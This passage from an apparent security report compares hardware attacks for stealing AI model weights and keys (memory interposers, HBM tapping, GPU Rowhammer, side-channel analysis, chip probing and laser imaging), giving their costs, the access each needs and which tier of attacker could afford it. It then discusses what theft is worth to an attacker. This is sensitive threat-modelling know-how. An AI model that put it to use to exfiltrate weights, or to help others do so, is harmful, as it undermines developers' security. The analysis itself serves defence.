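### The attacks compared

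In the table, "measured" means researchers reported the figure from their own work, "estimated" means a source gave it without testing it, and "calculated" means it follows from the prices and speeds above. The last column is a judgement based on RAND's budgets and skill levels, and assumes the attacker already has the necessary access. The equipment column leaves out the labour of developing each method, for which no defensible figures exist.

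| Attack | Target | Access | Equipment, laboratory or computing cost | Demonstrated | Growth with model size | Who could afford it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and TEE.fail | Keys in host memory | Server hardware and operating system | Under $1,000 (measured) | Attestation and application keys | Almost none | OC2 with a published method; OC3 to develop one |
| Battering RAM | SGX-protected host memory | Brief access to the motherboard | Under €50 (measured) | Reading and writing protected memory | None for keys; bytes for weights | OC2 with a published method |
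| DDRop | TEEs on DDR5 servers | Server hardware and operating system | No defensible figure | Forged TDX attestation | None for keys; bytes for weights | Probably OC3 |
| PCIe recording | Weights in transit | Server hardware, with link encryption off | No defensible figure | Whole networks of up to 15 million parameters | Bytes and number of links | Probably OC3 |
| Tapping HBM wires | Weights in HBM | Months with opened accelerators | $2.6–$5.1 million for 1 TB at one day per channel (calculated) | Nothing public | Number of accelerators | OC4 or OC5, if it works |
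| Altered HBM base die | Weights in HBM | Supply chain | No defensible figure | Nothing public | One implant per memory stack | OC5 |
| Cooling HBM | Weights in HBM | Accelerator on a bench | No defensible figure | Ordinary memory modules only | Number of accelerators | Unknown |
| Leftover local memory | Fragments of weights | Code on a shared GPU | $0 beyond GPU access (calculated) | About 80 MB of weights per query (estimated) | Bytes | OC2 |
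| GPU Rowhammer | Weights in GPU memory | Code on the same GPU | $0 beyond GPU access (calculated) | Memory dumps from a GDDR6 card | Bytes | OC3; not shown on HBM |
| Close-range correlation analysis | Weights in use | Accelerator with its cooler removed | Computing: $10 million for a billion weights, $10 billion for a trillion (calculated) | 9,564 weights from a small GPU (measured) | Number of weights | OC4 for a billion; nobody for a trillion at this speed |
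| Emissions at a distance | Weights in use | Antenna about a metre away | No defensible figure | Partial information about three weights | Number of weights | Nobody yet |
| Needle contact on the die | Data on internal wires | Opened chip | $0.5–$2 million to buy ion-beam tools (estimated) | Up to eight wires at once | Number of wires and accelerators | OC4 |
| Laser imaging of a key | Keys on the die | Opened chip | $150,000–$300,000 to locate the key (calculated) | Keys from older FPGAs | Almost none | OC4, if it works at 5 nm |
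| Laser imaging of weights | Weights on the die | Opened chip | $44–$88 billion for 1 TB (calculated) | 8,192 bits at once (measured) | Bytes | Nobody |

The equipment cost of a physical attack is a poor guide to which attackers a developer should fear. The cheapest attacks require control of the server, which a hosting company already has and an outsider may never get. Access is also harder to maintain for a long attack. An interposer can be installed in minutes with the help of one technician, while tapping HBM for months requires someone to account for four missing accelerators.

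A commercial thief also has to compare the cost of an attack with the model's value. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* measures that value by training cost and argues that an extraction cost of $50,000 or more would deter theft of models that cost $500,000 to $5 million to train. This is doubtful, because $50,000 is only 1 to 10 percent of the training cost. The paper advises extra protection for models that cost more than $50 million and warns that power analysis might be cheaper than physical reverse-engineering.

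By the same benchmark, $5 million of laboratory time to attack HBM would be a bargain if the model cost $100 million to train. The lack of a proven method therefore protects HBM from a well-funded thief more than the price of the laboratory does. A state may also pay more than the training cost if export controls prevent it from buying enough accelerators to train its own model.

Thieves will also look for cheaper ways to get the weights. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most leading AI developers are between RAND's second and third security levels, which are meant to stop professional hackers and crime syndicates respectively. Developers do not publish their levels, so this is an informed guess. If it is right, a state agency could probably steal weights over a developer's network without opening a chip. Physical attacks would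 become more attractive as network security improves. They already make more sense for a customer that has the machine in its own building but cannot get into the developer's network.
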